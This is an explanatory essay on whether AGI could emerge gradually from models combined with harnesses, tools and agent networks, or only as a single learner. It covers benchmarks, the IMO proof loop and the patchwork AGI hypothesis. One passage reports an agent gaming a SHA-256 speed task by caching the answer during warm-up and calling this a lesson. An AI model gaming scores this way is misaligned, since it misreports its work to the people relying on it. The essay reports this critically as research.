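# Whether AGI can arrive gradually through tools and agent loops or only as a single system that crosses a threshold

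## Models, harnesses and the three questions in the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, but researchers do not agree on a much more exact definition. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Other people use different criteria, for instance the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill without help.

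They also disagree about where AGI would first appear. Much of the AI that people now use for work is a language model inside other software, which feeds the model documents, runs the commands it writes and calls it again, sometimes hundreds of times for one request. On the assembled view, general capability can come from combining a model with tools, loops, planning and other agents. On the single-learner view, AGI must be one system that acquires new skills by itself, and a collection of parts does not count, however much work it does. Each view is less closely tied to a particular timing than it seems, though people usually expect combinations to improve gradually and a single learner to cross a threshold.

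### What a model does in one call

A model is a network with fixed weights, the numbers set by training. It turns input text into output text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as "a machine for continuing text". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes a single call to a model, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. Software translates the input into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the call ends once software has translated those back into text.

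A model on its own cannot act. It can write a command to list the files in a folder, but the command is only text until another program runs it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same distinction for tool calls, which are a model's structured requests for a search, a calculation or a file. The survey treats each request as a proposal that something outside the model has to check, carry out or refuse.

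A model also has no memory of earlier calls. Its weights do not change between calls, so any information from a previous call must be included in the text it receives, which is called the context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum length of its input and output combined. Codex resends the whole conversation history with each request, a design OpenAI chose partly so that its servers would not need a record of earlier requests. A chat product seems to remember an earlier conversation because its software puts text from that conversation, or notes on it, before the new message.

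The economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) used this forgetfulness in *Inference After Coding Agents* to test whether an agent picks a statistical analysis because the result looks good. They reset the agent, which is impossible with a human analyst, and reran it on subsamples of the data, counting how often it chose the same analysis.

### The harness as three procedures

A harness is the software that makes up for both gaps. It calls the model repeatedly, selects the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and determines when to stop. Many authors call it a "scaffold". An agent is a model together with a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to Trivedy's series of engineering posts for the software company LangChain in early 2026.

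Authors cut the harness up differently. Guo and colleagues list six components, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* treats every component as a servant of one aim, giving the model the context it needs at each step and nothing misleading. The most economical definition comes from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of agents on medical tasks. They start from the state of the job at step *t*, written *s*ₜ, which includes the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. A harness is then three procedures:

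- *C* builds the context. It selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model will see: *c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ).
- *U* executes the action and updates the state. It takes the model's action *a*ₜ, carries it out, collects the result and produces the next state *s*ₜ₊₁.
- *T* decides when to stop. The loop goes on as long as *T*(*s*ₜ) = 0.

The model sits between *C* and *U* and draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the context, *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ). All the information the model receives about the job passes through *C*, and all its effects on the world pass through *U*. Two agents with identical weights but different harnesses are therefore different agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarizes the roles this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes."

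The code for all this can be very short. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, presents the loop as a ten-line algorithm. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the history and calls the model again. If there is no tool call, the harness returns the response as the final answer. The model's output therefore usually ends the run, but the harness can also impose a time limit. Wang and colleagues end every run after an hour.

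### One agent at work

Bolin's example is a small job in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. He describes the opening request, the reading of the file and the reply. A fuller run of the same job, with note-taking and delegation added from other harnesses, could go like this.

1. The harness builds the context. It lines up general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
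2. The model outputs a plan: read the README, find out how the parts of the program connect, draw the diagram, check it. This is planning, and it happens through a tool call like any other. Codex has a tool for the purpose, and the harness stores the result.
3. The model outputs the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the history and calls the model again. That is tool use, and the second call is the loop.
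4. The program has dozens of source files, and reading them all would crowd the context. The model outputs a request for a sub-agent, with the instruction to find out which parts exchange data. The harness starts a second loop with a context of its own and hands back only the answer. This is delegation. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has tools to start, list, wait for and terminate such sub-agents.
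5. The model writes a few lines on what it has learned to a notes file. The file outlasts the session, so it serves as memory.
6. The model edits the README and then outputs a message with no tool call in it, reporting that the diagram is in place. The harness stops.

In Bolin's telling the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts over with a longer history.

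Planning, memory and delegation needed no new kind of mechanism here. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes sub-agents, parallel attempts and persistent memory as cases of the same composition, a model inside a harness. The model produced the plan in step 2 and the harness stored it, so it is not obvious which of them did the planning. A harness can also take on more of the planning. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has a harness called Triframe with planning ahead built into the software. It consults an advisor sub-agent before every action, whether or not the main model has asked for advice.

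Longer jobs are limited by the context window. In *Context engineering* (He 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, an agent compares eight review articles on organisms used in ageing research, which total about 329,000 tokens. The guide notes that models recall their context less accurately as it fills up, well before they reach the hard limit. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can go on working. Anthropic's version starts by default at 150,000 tokens. Compaction loses detail by design, and an aggressive summary can drop a fact that turns out to matter later. Another remedy is to keep notes in a file, which the agent can read in its next session. Without them, that session would start with no record of the eight articles.

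### The elicitation gap

If a score reflects both a model and its harness, a test with a poor harness will understate what the model can do. The elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score on a test and what it achieves with a better harness, can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, under light elicitation and 62.2% under heavy elicitation. That result covers one model on one benchmark, and a more specialised harness does not always help. When METR compared its default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the products of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither product did better with the two models METR tried.

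The gap matters to safety researchers because a better harness can later reveal a dangerous ability that a test missed. Davidson (2023) and co-authors use the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve a model after its initial development, such as web browsing, step-by-step prompting and use inside an agent. METR (2024) ran agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much modest extra effort would improve performance, and suggested a safety margin for improvements that a test had not yet captured. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats building harnesses as part of testing a model's full capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that leaves out the set-up as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

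The word "elicit" suggests, though, that the ability was in the model all along and the harness drew it out. Someone on the assembled side can describe the same 29 points as ability that the harness added, and the score is consistent with either description.

### Where, how and by what sign

The debate over AGI conflates three questions. The first is whether the capability lies in a model's weights or in the whole system. The second is whether it arrives gradually or suddenly. The third is whether people would recognise it by one test, by many tests, or by its effects in the world.

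On where capability lies, *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) takes the whole-system side in its title. It predicts that better models without an external coordination layer will not come close to closing the gap between their answers about what happens and their answers about what would have happened otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork AGI", in which general capability first appears in a group of agents, none of which is general alone. They name Eric Drexler as a forerunner because he argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from coordinated, task-bounded services than from one agent. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, a standard that suits the single-learner view. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*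 (2026) makes no claim about AGI, but it contains the best engineering observation in support of the weights side, which is that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve because the models can do more without outside support.

One way to test the location question is to remove the support. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) imagines a system that scores 80% on retrieving facts while the facts are still in its context. It scores 45% with a limited context and 20% a day later with no context. The paper concludes that the 80% measured the harness. It contrasts this system with one that does better with a search tool but does not collapse without it, because the tool extends an ability the system already has. The distinction is useful, but it will not persuade a convinced assembler, who can reply that nobody deploys an agent with its memory switched off and that many competent accountants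 would do badly without their files.

Another difficulty is that the boundary between model and harness can move, so an ability can start in one and end up in the other. *Coding or Cheating?* defines the harness as the non-learned code around the model, but Guo and colleagues describe newer harnesses whose routing and checking rules can be learned. They also describe training that puts planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model's parameters.

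Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that capability arrives suddenly. He argues that an AI that can improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it in a short time. Paul Christiano expects very fast change without a jump, with somewhat weaker systems having already transformed the economy before the strongest ones exist.

The idea of recognizing AGI with a single test goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *From Checklists to Clusters* proposes repeated measurements under changed conditions instead of a single measurement. Tomašev and colleagues would monitor networks of agents for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.

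### Why location does not fix timing

The familiar packages are "whole system, gradually" and "single model, suddenly". The opposite pairings are just as coherent.

A whole system could become general suddenly, even if none of its agents gained new skills. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network of specialised agents in which skills accumulate slowly, but they also allow for a rapid transition when somebody introduces a smarter orchestrator, the component that splits up tasks and sends each part to the right agent with the right tools. The new orchestrator would combine skills the agents already had. Tomašev and colleagues add that people might not notice the transition.

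*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how coordination can cross a threshold like this. Agents meet in pairs and choose to go or to defer. If both go, both lose; if they take complementary roles, they earn 4 points each on average, compared with 2.5 at the equilibrium without roles. Each agent infers its role from a noisy signal about past behaviour, and its actions in that role feed back into the signal. Stable roles emerge once the "loop gain" exceeds one. This gain is the product of how long identities persist, how capable the agents are, how clear the signal is, and how strong the shared conventions are. If the gain is 0.9, making the signal 20% clearer raises it to 1.08, and stable roles emerge even though no agent has become more capable.

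This theory describes players in a simple game, and the step from stable roles to general intelligence is a hypothesis. The same equations can produce either a sudden cascade of roles or a slow sequence in which one kind of role appears after another and an observer could follow the process. Which one occurs depends on the population's mix of conventions, so even within this one model, a distributed system can change suddenly or gradually.

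A single model could also become general by small steps, which is consistent with the idea of a single learner. In a hypothetical sequence, one release plans a long task without a planning tool. The next notices its own errors, where earlier versions needed a separate checker. A later one needs far fewer notes, and another learns to operate an unfamiliar program from its manual. The harness shrinks each time, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* suggests it would. At the end, one set of weights does everything that the definition in use requires, but no particular release clearly crossed the threshold.

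Recognition depends more on location. Developers can run standard tests on a single system before they release it, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a monolithic AGI would be identifiable this way. A patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival, so they want to monitor trends in what groups of agents can do as well as thresholds. In the orchestrator case, tests of the individual agents would return the same scores on Monday and Tuesday.

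## The view that tools and loops around one model add up to general capability

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so a collection of parts can qualify, just as a single network can. The simplest such collection is one model in one harness. The argument for this view is that a current model can already produce a passable first attempt at most written work in a single call, and that a fairly short list of defects keeps it from finishing the work. It cannot act, it forgets, it runs out of room to reason, and it makes errors that a second reading would catch. Engineers' remedies for these defects are tools, notes files and repeated calls. A model that writes code can also make new tools, so the set of tools is not fixed. If the remedies work, and keep working when combined, engineers can reach AGI without inventing a new kind of model.

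There is good evidence that tools and loops around a model can greatly improve its results on a particular kind of task, but much weaker evidence that such gains add up to general capability.

### What a harness is worth in training compute

The usual way to improve a model is to train it with more compute, meaning more calculation on more chips. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute as a common currency for techniques that developers apply after the original training. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

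1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its benchmark score, *p*, without the technique.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, *p*′.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need in order to reach *p*′.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

In one of their cases, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A second copy of the model had gone through fine-tuning, a short round of further training, to predict whether a solution was correct. It rated all 100 and the harness submitted the one with the highest rating. This combination scored higher than a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Other techniques came out in the same range, at very different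 running costs:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (a prompt to reason step by step) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
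| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. They estimated a gain of 1,200,000 for a mathematics model with fine-tuning and a majority vote over many answers, and acknowledged that some estimates in that group looked implausibly high. They also noted that many gains were narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. They suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, so gains of 20 and 26 can't be assumed to multiply to 520.

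The measure also fails for many agents. No amount of training lets a bare model run code or browse the web, so *C*′ does not exist for tasks that require either. An advocate of the assembled view could count this in the view's favour, since training cannot replace a harness for these tasks. But some of the survey's evidence comes from changing the model itself. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on human examples and ratings produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, with no change to the software around the model.

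Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap techniques would keep improving models, and later experiments in mathematics and social reasoning support this prediction. Those experiments do not settle how far the gains add up when techniques are combined, which was an open question in 2023.

### Compound systems and "unhobbling"

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, traces the name for this approach, "compound AI system", to a 2024 post from a group at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. The group observed that better results were coming increasingly from compound systems and less from language models alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) credits Zaharia and co-authors with defining the term as a system that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. It also notes that people use the term more or less interchangeably with "multi-agent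 system" and "language model pipeline".

The term "compound AI system" is still in use, but the claim attached to it can be more modest now. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports three case studies with images and text in which compound systems performed about as well as single models, with up to 60% less delay and 71% lower cost. These savings are useful, but they don't show that a combination can do something no single model can, which the assembled view depends on.

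Compound systems are also harder to improve than networks. Developers train a network with gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A search engine or ordinary code inside a compound system provides no gradient, so engineers tune these systems by trial and error or have a second language model propose better prompts or a better arrangement of the parts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder claim in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the obvious gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits on what a model can do in practice, to turn chatbots into agents, and tools into something closer to "drop-in remote worker replacements", software that a firm could put to work like a new remote employee. According to *situational awareness summarized part 1*,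 a forum summary of the series, he measured progress in factors of ten of "effective compute" and converted unhobbling into the same unit. This measure is close to the compute-equivalent gain and has the same weakness, because neither can convert gains on tasks that a bare model cannot do at all.

The first half of his forecast has come true. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, each with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. The agents proposed changes, ran experiments and revised their work throughout. The second half is harder to judge. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents behaved more like engineers optimising a product than like independent researchers. They took the best of three runs for each model on each task, and only 3 of the resulting 252 solutions contained an approach that went clearly beyond established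 ones. Most remote workers never invent a new method either, so this is a poor test of whether an agent could replace one, but it does suggest that hours of looping do not by themselves produce originality.

### One loop that changed a result

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, whose six problems require complete proofs. They disabled web search, code and all other tools, so the loop consisted of prompts and a rule for when to send them. The same model wrote and checked the proofs.

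1. The first prompt asks for a rigorous proof, or for an honest partial result if the model cannot find one. The drafts that Huang and Yang sampled were mostly poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning in one call, and it nearly always used them all.
2. The harness sends the draft back for the model to review and improve. This step gives the model a second reasoning budget.
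3. Another prompt instructs the model to act as a grader and forbids it to repair anything. The model writes a bug report, which classes each fault as a critical error that breaks the proof or as a gap in the justification.
4. Optionally, the model goes over the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof with the report in its context, and the harness returns to step 3.
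6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the check five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Repetition makes an unreliable checker usable. Suppose the checker misses a certain error one time in five. If five checks were independent, the error would survive all of them with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But requiring a proof to pass every check also rejects more sound proofs. If the checker wrongly objects to a sound proof one time in ten, the proof will pass all five checks only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so it helps to review the objections as well. These rates are made up for illustration. Huang and Yang did not measure their checker's error rates, and five checks by one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

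The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper reports this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) For the baselines, MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick its own best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Some of that difference comes from extra computation, because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

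A second contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, provides cleaner evidence because it took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, and MathArena ran the code itself. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd place.

The loop failed on the sixth Olympiad problem with all three models. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie on a grid, and repeated checks did not produce a better idea. The loop seems to help most when the model can already find the main idea of a proof but cannot complete the argument in one attempt.

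Huang and Yang say their loop converts "latent capabilities" into proofs, which implies that the ability is in the model. As with the elicitation gap, though, the scores fit equally well with the view that the ability comes from the model and loop together. The loop may contribute less in the future, since developers can raise a model's reasoning budget or train it to check its own work.

### Strong models that build harnesses for weaker ones

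People wrote the Olympiad prompts by hand. If every new kind of work needs human engineers to build a harness, much of the system's generality comes from the engineers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could build such harnesses.

Qian and colleagues gave a "builder" model the task instructions, 195 sample questions with answers, and code for calling a weaker "target" model, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The builder wrote a harness, ran it on the sample, examined the errors and revised it, averaging about five trial runs. The researchers then ran the finished harness on a hidden test of 3,900 questions.

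The questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. BigToM depends on whether a character has seen something change. Hi-ToM nests beliefs inside one another, up to four levels deep, and includes deception. MMToM-QA asks for a person's beliefs or goals given their actions in a household, and MuMA-ToM asks similar questions about several people. GPT-5.4-mini was the main target, and its share of correct answers depended heavily on who had built the harness:

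| Benchmark | No harness | Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself | Built by GPT-5.5 | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.503 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.569 | 0.649 | 0.803 | 0.87 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.412 | 0.619 | 0.842 | 0.98 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.857 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.875 | 0.939 |

GPT-5.4, the stronger model, averaged 0.619 without a harness. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.763 over all 57 runs with a harness, regardless of who built it, and its best run reached 0.912. Even with harnesses it had built itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged higher than GPT-5.4 did without one.

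GPT-5.4 had no harness in this comparison, though, and might have improved with one too. Results from a second target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, give some idea of how much. It scored 0.761 alone and averaged 0.871 with a harness, but nearly all of that gain came from BigToM, and the harness made its results worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that larger models often benefit more from added techniques. Both findings can be right, because a model needs some competence to use a tool at all, but once it answers most questions correctly, extra rules can fix few errors and can make correct answers wrong.

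Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the target model, GPT-5.4-mini, and into ordinary code. Scores tended to be higher when code answered a larger share of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini (correlation 0.72). In one run, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, code or fixed rules answered every question and the score was 0.879. The builder had worked out the structure of the questions once and written it into a program. BigToM was best suited to this approach, while builders could convert only about 36% of MuMA-ToM to code on average.

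A user who only wants correct answers has no reason to object, and the program is cheap to run. But the ability came from the builder, and the builder's model mattered far more than the software around it. With the same instructions and sample, GPT-5.5 produced harnesses that averaged 0.875, while a model that Qian and colleagues list as Grok-0.1 produced harnesses that averaged 0.563. Moving a builder from a neutral coding product to one made by the model's own developer changed the average by only 0.013. These results support the claim that one model in an ordinary harness can create specialised harnesses, but they also suggest that this ability is largely in the weights.

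### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A program that tracks who saw an object move doesn't help with unrelated tasks, such as completing a tax return. Li and colleagues tried to produce something more general by having Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness of another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds. Opus used LongCat's behaviour on three tasks from one family, system optimisation, and could change only the opening instructions, a few standing rules and some small automatic triggers.

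The resulting advice was for the agent to find out what the scoring program really rewards, attempt a larger structural change when progress stalls, and protect its best result from later mistakes. None of this was specific to those three tasks. In one task, a reminder to reconsider led the agent to switch from Python to C, a faster programming language, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

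Li and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it more widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.12 on the three original tasks and by 0.06 on other system optimisation tasks. With GPT-5.5 in place of LongCat, the gain within that family was 0.03. There was no clear gain on unrelated families, which is surprising because the advice sounds so universal. A rule about protecting the best result ought to have helped in model development tasks, where agents in the main experiment were worst at holding on to progress.

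The experiment was small, with four rounds on three tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that a more diverse starting set would probably help. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a harness is general because its instructions are worded generally.

An advocate of the assembled view can reply that no single harness has to be general if the agent can write a new one for each task, just as an accountant can make a new spreadsheet for each client. On this argument, the agent is what has to be general, and the harness it runs in can stay simple.

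The harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself are the closest test of this reply. They raised its average score by 0.17 in one coding product and 0.22 in another. About 62% of the combined gain came from BigToM, the benchmark most easily turned into code, and almost none came from MuMA-ToM. The model also had 195 questions with answers to practise on, while an agent doing an unfamiliar job often has no answers to check its work against.

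Li and colleagues also tested a more modest kind of self-made support, in which each agent wrote a file of lessons from one task and read it before attempting another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, and its complete failures fell from 13 in 57 runs to none, largely because its lessons were about checking constraints and undoing bad changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell by 0.017. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a lesson about caching (storing results for reuse) to data that hardly ever repeated.

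Gemini also recorded a trick as a transferable lesson. In a task to speed up the computation of SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint, the agent stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Its best score appeared to rise by 0.620, although the computation was no faster. An agent that writes its own harness and judges it by a score can end up with a harness that raises the score without improving the work. Human engineers can make the same mistake, but a system meant to work without them needs another way to notice it.

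### The chess engine

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a much more competent successor with the same architecture. OpenAI had trained o3 to search the web and use tools while reasoning. The imagined system could find any page it needed and download and run code. Building it would require better engineering and more training, but no scientific breakthrough. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this system would play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine.

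The system is good at chess for someone who wants to win games or analyse a position. Many definitions of AGI depend on whether a system outperforms people across a wide variety of tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their imagined system would arguably satisfy some of these definitions. But its chess skill came from the people who wrote the engine, and anyone with a laptop can get that engine. The system adds the ability to recognise that an engine would help, find one and operate it. That ability is useful for far more than chess, so the example is better evidence of general competence than of chess skill.

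If the players switched to a new chess variant for which no engine exists, a system that can only fetch programs would return to mediocre play, but one that can write and test its own engine would still have a chance. Qian and colleagues' builders did something similar to the latter when they wrote programs to answer questions about beliefs. Huang and Yang disabled every tool in the Olympiad loop, so all the mathematics came from the model. The objection that somebody else supplied the skill is therefore strong against the chess player but weak against the Olympiad loop.

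Narayanan and Kapoor do not think meeting such a definition would mean much. They expect their imagined system to fail badly at many real-world tasks, and they point out that it could not acquire new skills from experience without an update to its training. In their example, the system might complete a programming task that uses a software library released after its training if a user gave it enough documentation and guidance. But its weights would stay the same, so the next user would have to provide the same help.

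A harness could save the documentation, the guidance and the finished code, and put them in the next user's context. This works well when the saved item is self-contained, like a chess engine. Advice is harder to reuse because the model still has to identify when it applies. Opus, for example, spent six rounds on a caching lesson that did not apply.

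## The view that general capability will first appear among many agents

An agent that writes its own tools and notes still relies on a single model and has that model's weaknesses. Human organisations get round such limits by combining people with different skills. Some researchers expect AI to become general in a similar way, through groups of agents.

Eric Drexler set out an early version of this idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In his sense, a service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. Developing a new service also consists of bounded tasks, including collecting data, proposing designs and testing them, so AI services could take over that work too. The collection of services could then grow to cover any job people want done, although each service would remain narrow.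 AI research would speed up because the services doing it would improve, without any agent rewriting itself.

Drexler's model depends heavily on the services that develop other services. An advocate of the single-learner view could argue that anything able to work out what an arbitrary new task requires is already an AGI, and that the narrow services are its products. This objection fails only if development divides into separate tasks and no component has to understand the whole job.

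### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues keep Drexler's division of labour in their patchwork AGI hypothesis, but they worry most about an AGI that nobody plans. A developer who deliberately assembles an AGI from modules can build in safeguards, but there may be no such developer if general capability emerges from agents that many companies released for many purposes.

The hypothesis starts from the unevenness of current AI. A model can reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Harnesses make agents differ more, because a harness built for one field often encodes that field's knowledge and usual steps at the expense of other work. Agents in a network could make up for one another's weaknesses by passing tasks around.

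For example, a group of agents might produce a financial analysis report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

But the agents differ mainly in their tools. An engineer could remove the need for a group by giving one agent search, document parsing and code execution. The example would be better evidence for a patchwork if the agents had skills that one model could not easily combine.

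The economic argument for this view is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to create many specialised agents, along with routers to direct work among them. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. In this scenario, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate the agents and verify their work.

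But price determines which models get the work, not where general capability first appears. Suppose an expensive model can do every task that people routinely do, while cheap specialists handle 99% of the orders. The expensive model meets the definition of AGI that Tomašev and his co-authors use, and may have met it before the network did. Lower cost supports the patchwork view only if the specialists together become general while every single model still has serious gaps.

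Agents in a patchwork also need ways to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two protocols: MCP, which connects models to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents from different developers communicate. They think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents continues to take a lot of work, but if it comes to take almost none, the network could become more complex faster than anyone can develop safeguards for it.

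To apply their test for a patchwork AGI, whether a group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, they suggest tracking three things:

- the difficulty of the tasks that the most capable groups can complete;
- the rate at which new collaborations produce qualitatively new abilities;
- the formation of stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

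These measures may all rise continuously, with no obvious cut-off. Any claim about what an agent can do alone also needs a time limit. An agent that fails in an hour might succeed in a month, in which case the group added speed, not a new ability. People may be part of the network too. If the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow expert or physical tasks, Tomašev and his co-authors would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

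*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents among four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. That route begins once AGI exists, so it does not support the claim that groups of agents will reach AGI first.

### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, try to prove that specialists have an advantage over a single model. They treat the world's work as *K* distinct tasks. Each input consists of *D* numbers, called dimensions, but the inputs for any one task vary in far fewer independent ways, at most *d*ₘₐₓ. Photographs of one face, for example, have millions of pixels each but differ mostly in pose, expression and lighting.

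Their first argument is the "Average Trap". A single model has one set of weights, *θ*, and training chooses the weights with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) over all tasks. A specialist in task *k* would settle on its own best weights, *θ*ₖ*. If these differ between tasks, the single model has to compromise, and its loss exceeds the specialists' average by approximately

Σₖ (*α*ₖ/2) (*θ* − *θ*ₖ*)ᵀ *H*ₖ (*θ* − *θ*ₖ*),

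where *α*ₖ is the share of inputs that come from task *k* and *H*ₖ describes how steeply that task's loss rises as the weights move away from their best values.

A model with a single weight might have to do two equally common tasks. One task needs the weight to be 0 and has steepness 1, and the other needs it to be 1 and has steepness 4. The best compromise is 0.8, closer to the value the steeper task needs. The extra loss is then 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, whereas two specialist models, one for each task, would have no extra loss.

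The trap works here because one number cannot be both 0 and 1. But a large network can use the same weights to behave differently on different inputs, for example translating a French letter and totalling a column of figures. Liao and colleagues also assume, in the next step of their argument, that the model is large enough to fit all its training data perfectly, which leaves no conflict on that data to average out.

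Their second argument concerns how fast errors fall as the number of training examples, *N*, grows. The number of examples needed to cover a space rises exponentially with its dimensions. They therefore give the single learner an error of about *N*^(−1/*D*), and the group of specialists an error of about *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*ₘₐₓ). Dividing the second by the first gives

specialists' error / single learner's error ≈ *K* × *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*ₘₐₓ).

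With *K* = 10, *D* = 100 and *d*ₘₐₓ = 5, the exponent is 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19. For a million examples, the specialists' error is 0.63 and the single learner's is 0.87, a ratio of about 0.72. For a billion, the errors are 0.16 and 0.81, and the ratio is about 0.2. These figures ignore all constant factors, so they show only the direction and rough speed of the change. The ratio is also sensitive to the assumptions:

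| Version of the comparison | *N* = 10⁶ | *N* = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Each specialist learns only from its share of the data, *N*/*K* | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| As published, but the single learner also works in *d*ₘₐₓ dimensions | 10 | 10 |

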